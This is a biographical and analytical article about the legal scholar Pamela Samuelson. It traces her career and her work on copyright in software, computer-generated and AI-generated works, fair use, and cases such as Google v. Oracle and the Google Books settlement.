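# Pamela Samuelson: her career and her work on copyright in software and AI

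## Who is Pamela Samuelson, and what posts has she held?

Pamela Samuelson is an American legal scholar who studies how copyright applies to new technology. She is a professor of law at the University of California, Berkeley, where she has taught since 1996, and also belongs to the university's School of Information. In the 1980s she wrote about computer programs, when courts were just beginning to apply copyright law to them. She now writes about generative AI, meaning systems trained on very large collections of existing works to produce text, images or code.

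People consult her on AI and copyright partly because she started writing about it early. In 1986 she published an article on who should own a work that a computer generates. Van Houweling (2024), in *Preface*, the introduction to an issue of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in Samuelson's honour, calls that article "remarkably prescient". This is a Berkeley colleague's tribute, but the article's date supports the praise. Samuelson returned to AI authorship in 2020, and from 2023 she also addressed whether AI developers infringe copyright. She was the guest on The Dynamist's *Copyright Versus AI Part 1* (2025), the opening episode of a podcast series on the subject. The New York Times was then suing OpenAI, and other plaintiffs were suing Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. Those cases depend heavily on fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission, which she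 had been working on since a dispute over video recorders in the early 1980s.

### From Hawaii to Pittsburgh

Samuelson started her career outside technology and copyright. Justia's lawyer directory entry, *Pamela Samuelson*, lists a BA in history (1971) and an MA in political science (1972) from the University of Hawaii. She earned a JD, the standard American law degree, from Yale Law School in 1976. She then practised in New York as a litigation associate (a junior lawyer who works on court cases) at Willkie Farr & Gallagher. Her earliest article listed in Lessick (2002), *A Selective Bibliography*, dates from 1977 and deals with criminal sentencing.

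Samuelson joined the law faculty of the University of Pittsburgh as an assistant professor in 1981. She became an associate professor in 1984 and a full professor in 1987, and she stayed until 1996. During that time she also held visiting posts at the law schools of Columbia, Cornell and Emory.

Samuelson turned to copyright at Pittsburgh. In CopyBuzz's *Interview with Pamela Samuelson*, she traces her interest to the Betamax case, in which film studios sued Sony for selling a home video recorder. She was a new professor while the case was moving through the courts. The trial court found for Sony, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. People at parties would ask her whether taping a television programme could really be copyright infringement. "I recognised this was a pretty big deal," she recalls. In 1984 the Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit, holding that recording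 a broadcast to watch later is fair use and that Sony could keep selling the machines because they had substantial non-infringing uses.

She was impressed by Justice Stevens's reasoning in the Court's opinion. Congress had not thought about home recorders when it wrote the statute, millions of people already owned them, and the studios could show no harm so far. As she tells it, the Court concluded that judges should not extend copyright further than they have reason to believe Congress intended. She says she has reread the opinion many times, and her article *Fair Use for Computer Programs and Other Copyrightable Works in Digital Form* applies it to everyday acts such as keeping one copy of a program at the office and another at home.

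This is a recollection from decades later, but the dates support it. Her first article touching copyright came out in 1983 and her first on software in 1984. She also said at a Boston University symposium in March 1996 that she was in her fourteenth year of work on the legal protection of software (Cass, Bauer and colleagues, 1997, *Protecting Software and Information on the Internet*). That puts the start at about 1982, between the Ninth Circuit's decision and the Supreme Court's. She admitted there that she had sworn several times to stop writing about software, but that new versions of the problem kept drawing her back.

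By March 1986 she was principal investigator of the Software Licensing Project at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, also in Pittsburgh. There she wrote *Adequate Planning for Acquiring Sufficient Documentation about and Rights in Software* (1986), a memorandum sponsored by the US Department of Defense. It covers which documents and legal rights a buyer should secure at the time of purchase so that the buyer's own staff or a competing contractor can maintain the software later.

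Three years later she helped convene a meeting with Peter Menell, a younger scholar of software law who later became her colleague at Berkeley. Menell (2025) recounts in *On the Devolution of Copyright Scholarship* that Milton Wessel of Arizona State University asked the two of them and Dennis Karjala to run a conference on copyright in software. Wessel's model was the medical "consensus conference", at which experts try to agree on advice instead of arguing for a side. Ten law professors attended, including the three convenors. Few of them knew much about computing, so the first day began with tutorials on programming and the economics of the industry. The convenors drafted a report that night, and the group spent the second day marking it up.

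### Berkeley and its law and technology centre

Samuelson moved to Berkeley on 1 July 1996 with a joint appointment, split equally between the law school and the new School of Information Management and Systems (now the School of Information). According to Justia, she received her first named chair there, as Chancellor's Professor, in 2001 and her present one, the Richard M. Sherman Distinguished Professorship, in 2005. She has since held visiting posts at Harvard, Toronto and Melbourne, and the University of Amsterdam made her an honorary professor in 2002.

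Samuelson is a director of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology (BCLT), a research centre at the law school, as short biographies often note, but she did not found it. Shaw (2020), in *Flight Path*, a history that Berkeley Law published for the centre's 25th anniversary, credits the idea to Peter Menell, who had it in the early 1990s. Menell helped recruit Robert Merges to the faculty, and they raised the first funding with help from Ray Ocampo, then an executive at Oracle. By Menell's own account, he proposed the centre in 1992, drew up a plan and founded it with Merges. The anniversary and Justia's *Peter S. Menell* both indicate that the centre opened in 1995, before Samuelson arrived. Shaw writes only that she "helped bolster the center".

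Menell writes that he and Merges invited Samuelson to join them as a director of the centre after she came to Berkeley in 1996, but he gives no precise date. She was taking part in decisions about the centre by 1998, since Menell describes a disagreement from that year. The initial money, from a dozen law firms, had run out, and a new dean told the directors that the centre would have to pay for itself. By Menell's account, he, Merges and Mark Lemley wanted to look for sponsors, while Samuelson, who was then preparing the law and technology clinic that now bears her name, preferred to close the centre. The dean let the others try, and Menell signed up thirty firms at between $10,000 and $25,000 a year each.

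Only Menell tells this story, and he is hardly neutral. He was on the other side of the disagreement, and his article complains more broadly that many copyright professors have given up detached scholarship for advocacy. Whatever happened in that meeting, Samuelson stayed involved with the centre. She wrote a casebook, *Software and Internet Law* (2000), with the other three, and eWeek's *Pamela Samuelson* (2001) still gives her title as director. The title does not mean that she runs the centre, which by 2020 had 17 faculty co-directors and a separate executive director.

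### The MacArthur Fellowship and other honours

In June 1997, within a year of her move, Samuelson received a MacArthur Foundation fellowship, popularly called a "genius grant", which she held until 2002. The reasons given in the foundation's *About Pamela's Work* (1997) concern policy as much as scholarship. The foundation described her as committed to intellectual property rules that make information and knowledge widely available and leave the greatest possible room for free expression and inquiry. It highlighted the theme of how commercial law can protect the free flow of information, and mentioned her opposition to restrictive rights over scientific data. It also mentioned her part in organising the Digital Future Coalition in 1995, a broad alliance that argued for balanced copyright rules online.

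The coalition was part of a fight over the Clinton administration's published reading of copyright law for the internet. Under that reading, every temporary copy in a computer's memory would infringe, and access providers would be liable for their users' infringement even if they didn't know about it. Samuelson told CopyBuzz that she thought this was wrong as both law and policy, and that it made her an activist. In a comment that Graham (1997), *MacArthur to Samuelson*, carried on a librarians' mailing list, she said the fellowship showed that people who wanted balanced copyright law were right, and she gave librarians much of the credit for keeping the cause alive.

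Computing organisations, as well as legal and scholarly ones, have honoured Samuelson. She is a Fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, and writes a regular legal column for its magazine. The Anita Borg Institute, which supports women in computing, gave her its Women of Vision Award for Social Impact in 2005. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences elected her as a member in 2013, according to its *Pamela Samuelson*.

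In November 2023 hundreds of people came to Berkeley for a symposium on Samuelson's work, which led to the journal issue that Van Houweling introduces. The law school's dean, Erwin Chemerinsky, stressed that it was not a retirement party. Pierre Leval, a federal appeals judge, called her "a national treasure". His opinion carries some weight because his 1990 article *Toward a Fair Use Standard* is among the most influential writings on fair use.

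Samuelson still holds the Sherman chair and co-directs BCLT, according to *Pam Samuelson*, a conference biography from Stanford Law School. She also belongs to the faculties of the School of Information and of Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society. She chairs the board of Authors Alliance, a nonprofit she co-founded for authors who want their work widely read, and sits on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

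### The law behind her work

Copyright gives an author control over copying an original work, adapting it and distributing it to the public. It covers the author's expression, so it protects the wording of a cookery book but leaves anyone free to use the bread-baking method the book describes.

Under Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act, copyright never extends to "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery". The standard example of this limit is *Baker v. Selden*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1879. Selden had written a book explaining a bookkeeping system, and had tried and failed to patent the system. When Baker published a book on the same system, with sample ledger sheets, Selden's side sued for copyright infringement and lost.

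Even where a work is protected, section 107 of the Act permits fair use. Courts weigh four factors together:

1. **The purpose and character of the use.** A critic who quotes a novel in order to review it has a better claim than a rival publisher who reprints the same passage. A transformative use, meaning one with a new purpose or character, weighs towards fair use.
2. **The nature of the copyrighted work.** Courts allow more copying from a technical manual than from a poem.
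3. **The amount taken.** Two lines of a long biography are easier to defend than a chapter, though Betamax owners taped whole programmes and the Supreme Court still found fair use.
4. **The effect on the market for the work.** In the Betamax case both sides accepted that the studios had suffered no harm so far, and the studios could offer only speculation about harm to come.

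## What did she argue about copyright in software and in works made by computers?

Samuelson's arguments about software start from the fact that people write a program as text but buy it for what it makes a machine do. Copyright developed around books, music and pictures, and in the 1980s she doubted that it could protect a program's text without also protecting the process the machine carries out.

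### Machine-readable programs

Programmers write source code, which people can read. Another program usually translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The US Copyright Office was at first unsure whether it could register programs. The Supreme Court had held in 1908 that a piano roll was part of a mechanical device and so was not a copy of the music, and object code somewhat resembled a piano roll. From the mid-1960s the Office accepted programs under its "rule of doubt" if applicants deposited a full text.

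Congress did not want this question to hold up the Copyright Act of 1976, so it created the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) to study it. In 1978 CONTU recommended copyright for programs. It argued in its report, which Digital Law Online reproduces, that copyright leaves programmers free to read one another's code and reuse the ideas in it, whereas a patent blocks use of the process itself and trade secrecy keeps the text hidden. The commissioners also denied that programs are machine parts, comparing them to videotapes, which nobody considers part of a projector. Commissioner John Hersey, a novelist, argued in his dissent, also on Digital Law Online, that a program in usable form becomes part of the machine, so copyright is the wrong law for it. Congress sided with the majority and amended the Act in 1980.

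Samuelson sided with Hersey in "CONTU Revisited", an article of about a hundred pages in the Duke Law Journal's September 1984 issue, which made the case against copyright for programs "in machine-readable form". She argued that copyright protects works that inform or please people. A manual on payroll procedure informs its readers, who must still do the payroll themselves. The object code of a payroll program conveys nothing to a human reader and is useful only for making a computer carry out the procedure, so a copyright in it comes close to a copyright in a working device.

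US law leaves the protection of working devices to patents. A patent applicant has to show that the invention is new and explain publicly how it works, but a copyright owner doesn't have to do either. A company that sells only object code can therefore keep its source code secret and still hold an exclusive right for decades. In Samuelson's view, the public then gives up its freedom to copy and learns nothing in return.

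By the time she published this, the courts were already moving the other way. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a small computer maker had copied Apple's operating system onto its own machines so that they would run Apple software. Franklin argued that the programs were processes or methods of operation, which Section 102(b) excludes from copyright. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, answered that this reasoning would leave every program unprotected, contrary to what Congress intended. The case also shows a practical weakness in Samuelson's position. Franklin had not tried to write its own operating system, and without copyright in object code Apple would have had little defence against it, so opponents of that copyright needed to propose another form of protection.

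### A separate law for software

Her fullest answer came ten years later, after judges had tried both broad and narrow protection. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), the owner of a dental laboratory had hired Whelan to create a business program, then written his own in a different language for a different computer. The Third Circuit still found infringement because he had copied her program's structure. The court treated the program's purpose as the unprotected idea and everything not necessary to that purpose as protected expression. Since programmers can nearly always achieve a purpose in several ways, this test protected almost everything in a program.

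The Second Circuit rejected that approach in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). It told courts to divide a program into levels, from its general purpose down to its code, and then filter out anything that is dictated by efficiency or outside constraints or is in the public domain. Courts consider only what remains when they compare the two programs.

Samuelson thought that neither approach focused on the right thing. In *A Manifesto Concerning the Legal Protection of Computer Programs* (1994), she, the computer scientist Randall Davis, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the law professor Jerome Reichman argued that a program's value lies in its behaviour. Someone who buys a spreadsheet wants the total to change when a figure changes, and never looks at the code. Two teams can write completely different code that behaves the same way, so copyright in the text does not stop a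 rival from reproducing the behaviour that customers pay for.

Judges can try to close this gap by extending copyright to a program's structure and behaviour, as in *Whelan*, but then they protect functional designs for decades. Patents also fit badly, because they reward inventions that go well beyond what skilled people would find obvious, whereas most progress in software comes from small improvements and skilled combinations of known techniques. Much of that know-how is visible in the finished product, so a competitor can copy it before the first developer has recovered the cost. The four authors expected the law to keep swinging between too much protection and too little.

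Samuelson and her colleagues proposed sui generis protection, meaning a right designed for software alone, mainly to stop rivals from selling close imitations for long enough to give the innovator a fair start in the market. They sketched two ways of doing this, which Ginsburg sets out in *Four Reasons and a Paradox* (1994): a rule against unfair copying, and a public register of innovative software know-how that others could pay to use. In a shorter report for engineers, Davis, Samuelson and colleagues likened their work to debugging. They said that lawyers and programmers had each been relying on unstated assumptions, and that the repairs might be fairly small once these were in the open.

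Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia, objected that the authors conceded the software industry was thriving and offered no evidence that copyright was holding it back. She also thought it risky to write a special law for a market that did not yet exist, and cited a 1984 statute on computer chips whose definitions had soon gone out of date. She pointed out that courts struggle to draw the line between a protected work and its unprotected function in software, but that they struggle with the equivalent line in histories and plays too. She thought copyright already protected some of what programs do.

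Ginsburg also explained why Congress was unlikely to act. In April 1994 the members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, then the main world trade treaty, agreed to protect programs as literary works. They had negotiated for years and had no reason to start again. Software companies also had little reason to push for change, since under the register they would have been paid when others used their work but could no longer have refused permission.

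Ginsburg was right about the politics, and Congress never enacted the proposal. On the substance, later cases partly supported each side. Courts adapted copyright to software, as Ginsburg had expected, but largely by narrowing it, and she had complained that *Altai* excluded too much from protection. Samuelson came to accept the result. In *The Uneasy Case for Software Copyrights Revisited* (2011), she judged that early doubts about software copyright had been justified at the time, but that the case for it had since improved.

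### Merger and *Google v. Oracle*

With no new statute, the dispute was over how far copyright in a program extends. In *Brief Amicus Curiae of Copyright Law Professors*, filed in *Lotus v. Borland*, Samuelson argued that the methods contained in a program belong to patent law. Borland had copied the menu commands of the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet so that users could keep the macros (small automated routines) they had written for 1-2-3. In 1995 the First Circuit ruled for Borland and compared the commands to the buttons on a video recorder.

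*Google v. Oracle* raised the same issue on a larger scale. Sun Microsystems had created the Java programming language in the 1990s, together with a large stock of ready-made functions. Programmers reach these functions through an application programming interface (API), a set of names and rules for calling on them. To find the larger of two numbers, for example, a programmer writes a call such as `java.lang.Math.max(4, 6)` and gets back 6. Three pieces of code are involved:

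- **The call** is the line that the programmer writes.
- **The implementing code** compares the numbers.
- **The declaration** connects the two. It gives the function its name and its place in the hierarchy, and states what goes in and what comes out.

Google wanted Java programmers to be able to write apps for its Android phone system using the calls they already knew. It first asked Sun for a licence, but Sun insisted that it adopt all 166 packages of functions, many of them useless on a phone. Google then wrote its own implementing code for 37 packages and copied their declarations, about 11,500 lines or 0.4 per cent of the Java program. Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and sued Google.

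The merger doctrine denies protection to expression when there are only one or a few ways to express an idea or function. Whether it applied here depended on when a court counts the alternatives. Sun could have called its function "larger" or "biggest" when it wrote the declarations. Once millions of programmers had learned `max`, any platform had to use that name in that position for their calls to work. The trial judge found the declarations unprotectable, both as a method of operation and under the merger doctrine. In 2014 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that also hears patent cases, considered the alternatives Sun had when it wrote the declarations and reversed the ruling.

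Google asked the Supreme Court to decide whether copyright covers a system or method simply because its author could have written it differently. Samuelson (2014) supported that request as the professors' lead lawyer in *Brief of Amici Curiae Intellectual Property Professors*. The Court refused to hear the case, which went back for a trial on fair use. The jury found for Google, but the Federal Circuit overturned the verdict. When the Supreme Court later took the case, 24 of the 27 outside briefs supporting Google urged it to hold the declarations unprotectable.

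The Court ruled for Google in April 2021 on the ground of fair use. It assumed "purely for argument's sake" that copyright covered the declarations. Only the two dissenting justices decided that question, and they concluded that copyright did cover them. Justice Breyer, whose 1970 article had raised the doubts that Samuelson revisited in 2011, wrote the Court's opinion. He reasoned that declarations were further from the core of copyright than implementing code, and that much of their value came from the effort programmers had put into learning them.

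Lemley and Samuelson (2021), in *Interfaces and Interoperability After Google v. Oracle*, said the Court had sidestepped the issue. They welcomed the result, but said that fair use gives developers incomplete protection. They also feared that the Federal Circuit would read the Court's silence as approval of its own 2014 decision. A company that wanted to control its interface could then add a patent claim to its lawsuit so that any appeal would go to that court. They were watching one such appeal, by SAS Institute against a firm whose software ran programs written in the SAS language. SAS lost in 2023.

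Lemley and Samuelson wrote that between 1992 and 2014 appeals courts had agreed almost unanimously that programmers may copy what compatibility requires, although the judges gave different legal reasons. They preferred Section 102(b) to merger as the reason for leaving interfaces unprotected by copyright. The choice matters because merger depends on how many alternatives the designer had, and Oracle had won on that question at the Federal Circuit. Under Section 102(b), as the First Circuit had said in *Lotus*, a method of operation is still a method even if its designer could have chosen many others.

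The case was awkward for their argument, however, because Google had taken only 37 packages. Many Android apps would not run on other Java systems, and many Java programs would not run on Android. The Federal Circuit therefore considered the talk of compatibility disingenuous. Lemley and Samuelson admitted that earlier defendants had generally aimed at full compatibility, and suggested that this may be why the justices found fair use a safer basis for their decision.

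### Who owns what a computer writes?

In her 1986 article "Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works", Samuelson asked who should own the output of a program. CONTU had dismissed the problem by treating a computer as a tool, like a camera, but Samuelson thought that programs could produce text that neither their programmers nor their users had foreseen. Some citations date the article to 1985, but Grimmelmann (2016), in *There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work*, also gives 1986.

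Suppose a woman buys a story-writing program. She types in two names, a town and a crime, and the program prints a short detective story. She rewrites the ending and sells the story to a magazine, and a second magazine reprints it without paying. Nobody can sue the second magazine for infringement unless someone owns the copyright in the story.

**The machine** is the easiest candidate to rule out. US copyright exists to encourage people to create and publish, and a computer does not need encouragement. It also cannot sign a contract or sell a licence.

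**The programmer** has a better claim, since the story would not exist without the program. But the program can produce countless stories, and the programmer has never seen this one. The buyer has already paid to use the program, so giving the programmer ownership of every story would reward the programmer twice. Later decisions fit this reasoning. Samuelson cites *Design Data v. Unigate* (2017), in which an appeals court held that drawings made with a design program were not adaptations of it unless they contained some of its own expression.

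US law requires joint authors to intend to combine their work, and the programmer and the customer have never met, so joint ownership would be hard to justify. It would also give the programmer a share in every customer's stories and require each publisher to deal with another owner.

Samuelson chose the remaining candidate, **the user**. The user caused this particular story to exist, has it in hand, and will decide whether it is worth improving and selling. The claim is weaker because the user may have contributed little to the story, in this case only four typed details. Samuelson's case rests more on who can make good use of the copyright than on who was creative.

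Her column *AI Authorship?* in Communications of the ACM (2020) reaches a more conditional version of the same answer, that if anyone needs to own the output, it should be the user. She added the practical reason that officials and judges will usually be unable to tell a machine's work from a person's. She also described a messier process than the detective story's. The team behind The Next Rembrandt, a computer-generated portrait in the painter's style, had combined data, models and software that might have come from several owners. Hedrick, in *I "Think," Therefore I Create*, accordingly treats the owner of the data as another claimant. Other countries had already reached different answers. Britain and New Zealand gave computer-generated works a short copyright, and two Chinese courts had disagreed about whether an AI-generated text could have one.

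American law has not adopted her solution. Nobody owns a work generated entirely by a machine. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) confirms that copyright requires a human author, and Samuelson's *AI Authorship Revisited* (2025) reviews its reasoning. People keep the copyright in what they contribute themselves, including a creative selection or modification of AI output. Even detailed prompts are not enough to give the user copyright in the output, because the same prompt can produce different results and the user does not control how the system turns it into words or pictures. In the detective story example, the woman would own her new ending, and the second magazine could freely reprint the rest.

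Samuelson's 2025 column does not repeat her case for the user. Some commentators had suggested that a person becomes the author of an output by choosing to adopt it. She notes that this conflicts with the old rule that finding a beautiful rock does not give the finder a copyright in its shape. Her own case is hard to fit into the present rule for the same reason, because in 2020 she had counted the user's discovery of an output's commercial value in the user's favour. Such a discovery may be a good reason to give someone a right, but it does not make that person an author.

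The courts have upheld the Copyright Office so far. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its author, and lost in the federal appeals court in Washington in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That refusal leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it. In October, Mills (2026), in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*, described the rule as unchanged.

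The human authorship requirement is hard to enforce. Samuelson observes that Thaler could easily have registered his picture if he had not disclosed how he made it. Blaszczyk (2025), in *Posthuman Copyright*, goes further, arguing that the law demands so little human input that its commitment to human authorship is only nominal. *Allen v. Perlmutter*, which was pending when Blaszczyk wrote in August 2025, is a closer case than Thaler's because Jason Allen claims to be the author himself, based on the hundreds of prompts he used to make his image.

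## How has she carried her arguments to engineers, authors and courts?

Programmers rarely read law reviews, so Samuelson has also written for them. She has been a contributing editor of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM (CACM) since 1990. In her column there, "Legally Speaking", she usually explains one lawsuit or policy proposal.

In June 1990 a federal judge in Boston held that Paperback Software had infringed the copyright in Lotus 1-2-3 by copying its menu commands into a cheaper spreadsheet. The ruling worried many engineers, and anyone making a program that worked like an existing one now needed to know how far it reached. Samuelson discussed it that November in an early column, *How to Interpret the Lotus Decision (And How Not To)*. The same judge later made the ruling against Borland that the First Circuit reversed.

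She often returns to a long case as it develops. She wrote columns on *Google v. Oracle* after the jury's verdict in 2016, while Google was asking the Supreme Court to take the case in 2019, and after the Court ruled in 2021. She was also filing briefs in the case, so she was explaining the law to her readers while arguing for one side.

### Briefs and the Samuelson Clinic

Samuelson addresses judges mainly through amicus briefs, legal arguments filed by people who are not parties to a case. Menell recalls that she started one in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) and wrote it with him and Dennis Karjala. Accolade had copied Sega's object code to learn how to make games that would run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit held that this was fair use, and Menell says the court adopted the brief's proposed approach.

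In *Lotus v. Borland*, the First Circuit reached the result Samuelson wanted but used different reasoning. Her brief argued for the filtering test from *Altai*. Menell and Karjala thought the trial judge had made a more basic mistake, and filed a separate brief asking whether Section 102(b) allowed copyright in a menu command hierarchy at all. The court decided largely on that ground and found the *Altai* test of little help. Menell's account of the ruling describes the success of his own brief, but the court's opinion supports him on this point.

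Libraries, artists and researchers also have a stake in such cases, and few of them can pay for a lawyer. The Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic at Berkeley represents them. Schultz (2024), in *Pam Samuelson and the Emergence of the Technology Law and Policy Clinical Movement*, describes how it began. In January 1999 Lawrence Lessig, then a Harvard law professor, sued to overturn a statute that had lengthened copyright by twenty years. Schultz and other Berkeley students wanted to help, so they sent research to an open website that collected arguments for the case. But they had no supervisor and no client, while their friends in the law school's death penalty and human rights clinics were representing real people.

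When the students proposed a clinic of their own, people in existing law school clinics were sceptical. They saw technology law as work for companies and suspected that students would end up helping startups raise money. Samuelson had already been considering the idea and became its main champion on the faculty. She and the students answered these doubts by ruling out corporate clients.

According to Schultz, the faculty voted in 2000 to create the clinic. Menell dates its founding to 1999 and reports that Samuelson and her husband, the technologist Robert Glushko, funded it. Catherine Crump, not Samuelson, directed it in 2023–24, according to the masthead of the Berkeley Technology Law Journal (2024).

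Students act as the lead lawyers on cases, supervised by experienced lawyers. Much of their work concerns section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which bans tools for breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. Samuelson argued in 1999 that the ban was too broad because it could outlaw a tool even if people mainly used it for lawful purposes.

*Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004) shows what she was worried about. Chamberlain made garage door openers that contained software, and Skylink sold a universal remote control that worked with them. Chamberlain claimed that the remote was an illegal tool for accessing its copyrighted program. The clinic filed briefs for Consumers Union, a consumer group, arguing that Chamberlain was trying to turn copyright into a monopoly on remote controls. Chamberlain lost in the district court and again in the Federal Circuit, which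 required a connection between bypassing a software lock and infringing a copyright. There was no such connection here, because homeowners don't infringe copyright by opening their own garage doors.

The Copyright Office also considers exemptions from the ban every three years. Applicants must gather evidence that the lock prevents a lawful use, which costs more than most libraries or teachers can afford. Schultz reports that students in such clinics have helped win dozens of exemptions for groups including security researchers, teachers and people with disabilities.

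He counts more than thirty technology law clinics worldwide and gives Samuelson much of the credit. He has reason to be grateful to her, having been her student and later co-director of her clinic before he founded another at New York University. The best evidence of her direct influence is that she and Glushko helped establish five more clinics, at American University, Fordham, Colorado, Ottawa and Amsterdam. Other law schools might have started theirs anyway as the internet grew.

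### The Electronic Frontier Foundation

Samuelson's longest tie to an advocacy group is with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). Mitchell Kapor, one of her co-authors on the 1994 software manifesto, helped found it in 1990. She became a public policy fellow there in 1997, joined the board in 2000 and was vice chair from 2009. In September 2019 EFF announced that she would succeed the technologist Brian Behlendorf as chair.

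Gigi Sohn, a communications lawyer, has since become chair. She already had that title in a September 2025 release quoted by FOSS Force (2026). Samuelson was still on the board in April 2026.

In its 2019 announcement, EFF praised Samuelson for positions it shared, including her opposition to the CASE Act, a bill to create a small claims board for copyright disputes. She had held workshops on the proposal and, with Kathryn Hashimoto, published the concerns of eighteen scholars. Some of them doubted that the board was constitutional, and others feared that people would abuse it. Congress passed the bill in 2020.

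### The Google Books settlement

In the 2000s Google began scanning the collections of large libraries, most of them academic, so that people could search inside the books. It scanned about twelve million books, about ten million of them in copyright, according to Carroll (2024), *Committed to Copyright's Constitutional Role*. The Authors Guild, which mainly represents people who write for a commercial market, sued in 2005, as did a group of publishers. Google argued that its copying was fair use.

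In October 2008, after thirty months of negotiation, the two sides proposed a settlement of more than 300 pages. Google would pay $125 million, and a new Book Rights Registry would administer the money. The agreement would also set up a market for digital books, allowing Google to do far more than offer a search service.

The lawsuit was a class action in which three authors and the Guild claimed to represent all authors, and the settlement would bind every author who did not opt out. This mattered most for orphan works, whose copyright owners cannot be found. Those owners would not opt out, so Google would in effect get a licence to their books that no competitor had.

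Samuelson wrote to Denny Chin, the judge who had to decide whether the settlement was fair to the whole class. She objected that the Guild did not speak for the academics who had written most of the scanned books. For example, a historian whose monograph sold a few hundred copies in 1985 earns almost nothing from it now and would probably be glad if more people read it. A novelist who lives on royalties, however, has good reason to restrict free access, so a settlement negotiated by the novelist's representatives may suit the historian badly.

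Carroll, a law professor at American University, was among those who signed her second letter. They welcomed the idea of a digital library and suggested changes that would have met many of her concerns, but warned against leaving access to books "in the hands of one company and one registry". She also thought the parties were asking too much of a court. Their dispute was over whether Google could scan books and show short extracts. She thought Congress, which was already considering orphan works, should decide what to do about them.

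She also argued against the Google Book Search settlement outside court, in at least seven Huffington Post articles and a 2009 CACM column, *The Dead Souls of the Google Book Search Settlement*. Her clinic and EFF filed a separate objection for authors and publishers of books on subjects such as abortion and domestic violence. Google could record which pages each person read, and the settlement didn't limit what it did with that information. The authors feared that this would scare readers away.

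Chin rejected the settlement on 22 March 2011 as "not fair, adequate, and reasonable". Carroll finds that his opinion closely follows many of Samuelson's points. The US Department of Justice and the French and German governments had also objected, and nobody can say how the judge would have ruled without her letters. Carroll thinks she and her fellow objectors had identified the central defect, which was the use of a class action to make rules for people with such different interests.

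With no settlement, the courts had to decide whether Google's copying was fair use. Chin held in 2013 that it was, and the Second Circuit upheld him in 2015 in an opinion by Judge Pierre Leval. Leval reasoned that a search index serves a different purpose from the books in it. It tells people which books contain a phrase, and the short extracts help them judge whether a book is relevant. Google had copied each book in full, but it could not have built a complete index otherwise, and it showed too little of any book to replace buying it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Guild's appeal in 2016.

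The settlement would have given permission to Google alone. The ruling set a precedent that any other company or library can rely on.

### Authors Alliance

The settlement dispute had shown Samuelson that authors who care more about being read than about being paid had no organisation representing them. She invited some of the academics who had supported her objections to help form one, and they launched Authors Alliance in May 2014. She still chairs its board.

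The group gives courts and officials an account of what authors want besides the Guild's. It is also a regular client of the law clinics. In the Copyright Office's 2015 round of exemptions, for example, it joined film scholars and university teachers in asking that multimedia e-book authors be allowed to take clips from copy-protected films.

Authors Alliance does not necessarily speak for authors in general. Professors draw a salary whether or not their books sell, so they can afford to give their work away. Menell similarly points out that copyright scholars have secure jobs, unlike most novelists and musicians.

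### Is she against copyright?

People have called Samuelson an enemy of copyright since at least the 1990s. Her work on software led to the nickname "Darth Vader of the software industry". She drew more criticism after publishing *The Copyright Grab* in Wired in January 1996. In it, she listed eight faults in the Clinton administration's plans for copyright online and urged readers to stop the copyright industries from rushing the plans through Congress. When she became chair of EFF in 2019, CreativeFuture, a group that campaigns for stronger copyright protection, accused her of being "bent on destroying copyright protection".

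Carroll says the opposite is true. The US Constitution lets Congress grant copyright to promote progress, and he argues that Samuelson has always been loyal to that purpose. In his view, she opposes only proposals that would bend the law to favor powerful private interests over the public. He is her friend and has joined several of her projects, but much of her work fits his description.

In 2009 Samuelson and Tara Wheatland, a former clinic student, criticised courts for awarding copyright damages near the top of the permitted range where there was little evidence of harm. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, without proof of actual loss, so a person who shared twenty songs could owe $3 million. The record industry sued about 35,000 individuals for file sharing between 2003 and 2008. Samuelson and Wheatland wanted Congress and the courts to reform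 the rules on these damages.

Software is the hardest part of her record to defend against the charge, because in 1984 she opposed copyright in machine-readable programs. Carroll reads her 2011 reassessment as finding that the economic case for software copyright had weakened again in this century, and he does not claim that she later came to support it. In the reassessment, she accepted that software copyright would last for decades whether or not the industry needed it.

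Menell's criticism is more careful than CreativeFuture's. He places Samuelson among the leaders of what he calls the copyleft movement, a group of scholars and activists sceptical of copyright. He also lists her among the followers of John Perry Barlow, the EFF co-founder who questioned whether the internet needed copyright. His evidence for the second claim is weak. He quotes another follower describing his own conversion, but for Samuelson he cites only biographical pages, and the one announcing her as EFF's chair does not mention Barlow.

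He is more persuasive about *The Copyright Grab*. He grants that it exposed real flaws in how officials had drawn up the plans, and that she raised legitimate concerns about the balance of control over digital works. But he complains that she played down the copyright owners' fear of piracy and had no balanced plan to deal with it. Three years later Napster let tens of millions of people copy music without paying, and record sales fell sharply.

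Menell also defends the DMCA, which Congress passed in place of the original plans. He argues that the market for DVDs could flourish because the Second Circuit upheld the Act's ban on tools for breaking digital locks, and that subscription services depend on such locks. The Act also partly met Samuelson's objections by shielding internet services from liability for their users' infringement if they follow certain rules. Judging by the garage door case, she seems to have been right about how companies would try to use the ban, but the growth of streaming suggests that she underestimated how much it would help the supply of films and music.

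Samuelson's most direct answer to the charge that she wants to abolish copyright is the Copyright Principles Project, a group she convened in 2007 that spent years on proposals to improve the system. Carroll, a member, remembers wide-ranging and sometimes intense discussions of the whole of copyright law. The group's report, written up with the copyright scholar Jessica Litman, made 25 recommendations. One was to encourage more owners to register their works, which would make it easier for others to find the owners and ask permission.

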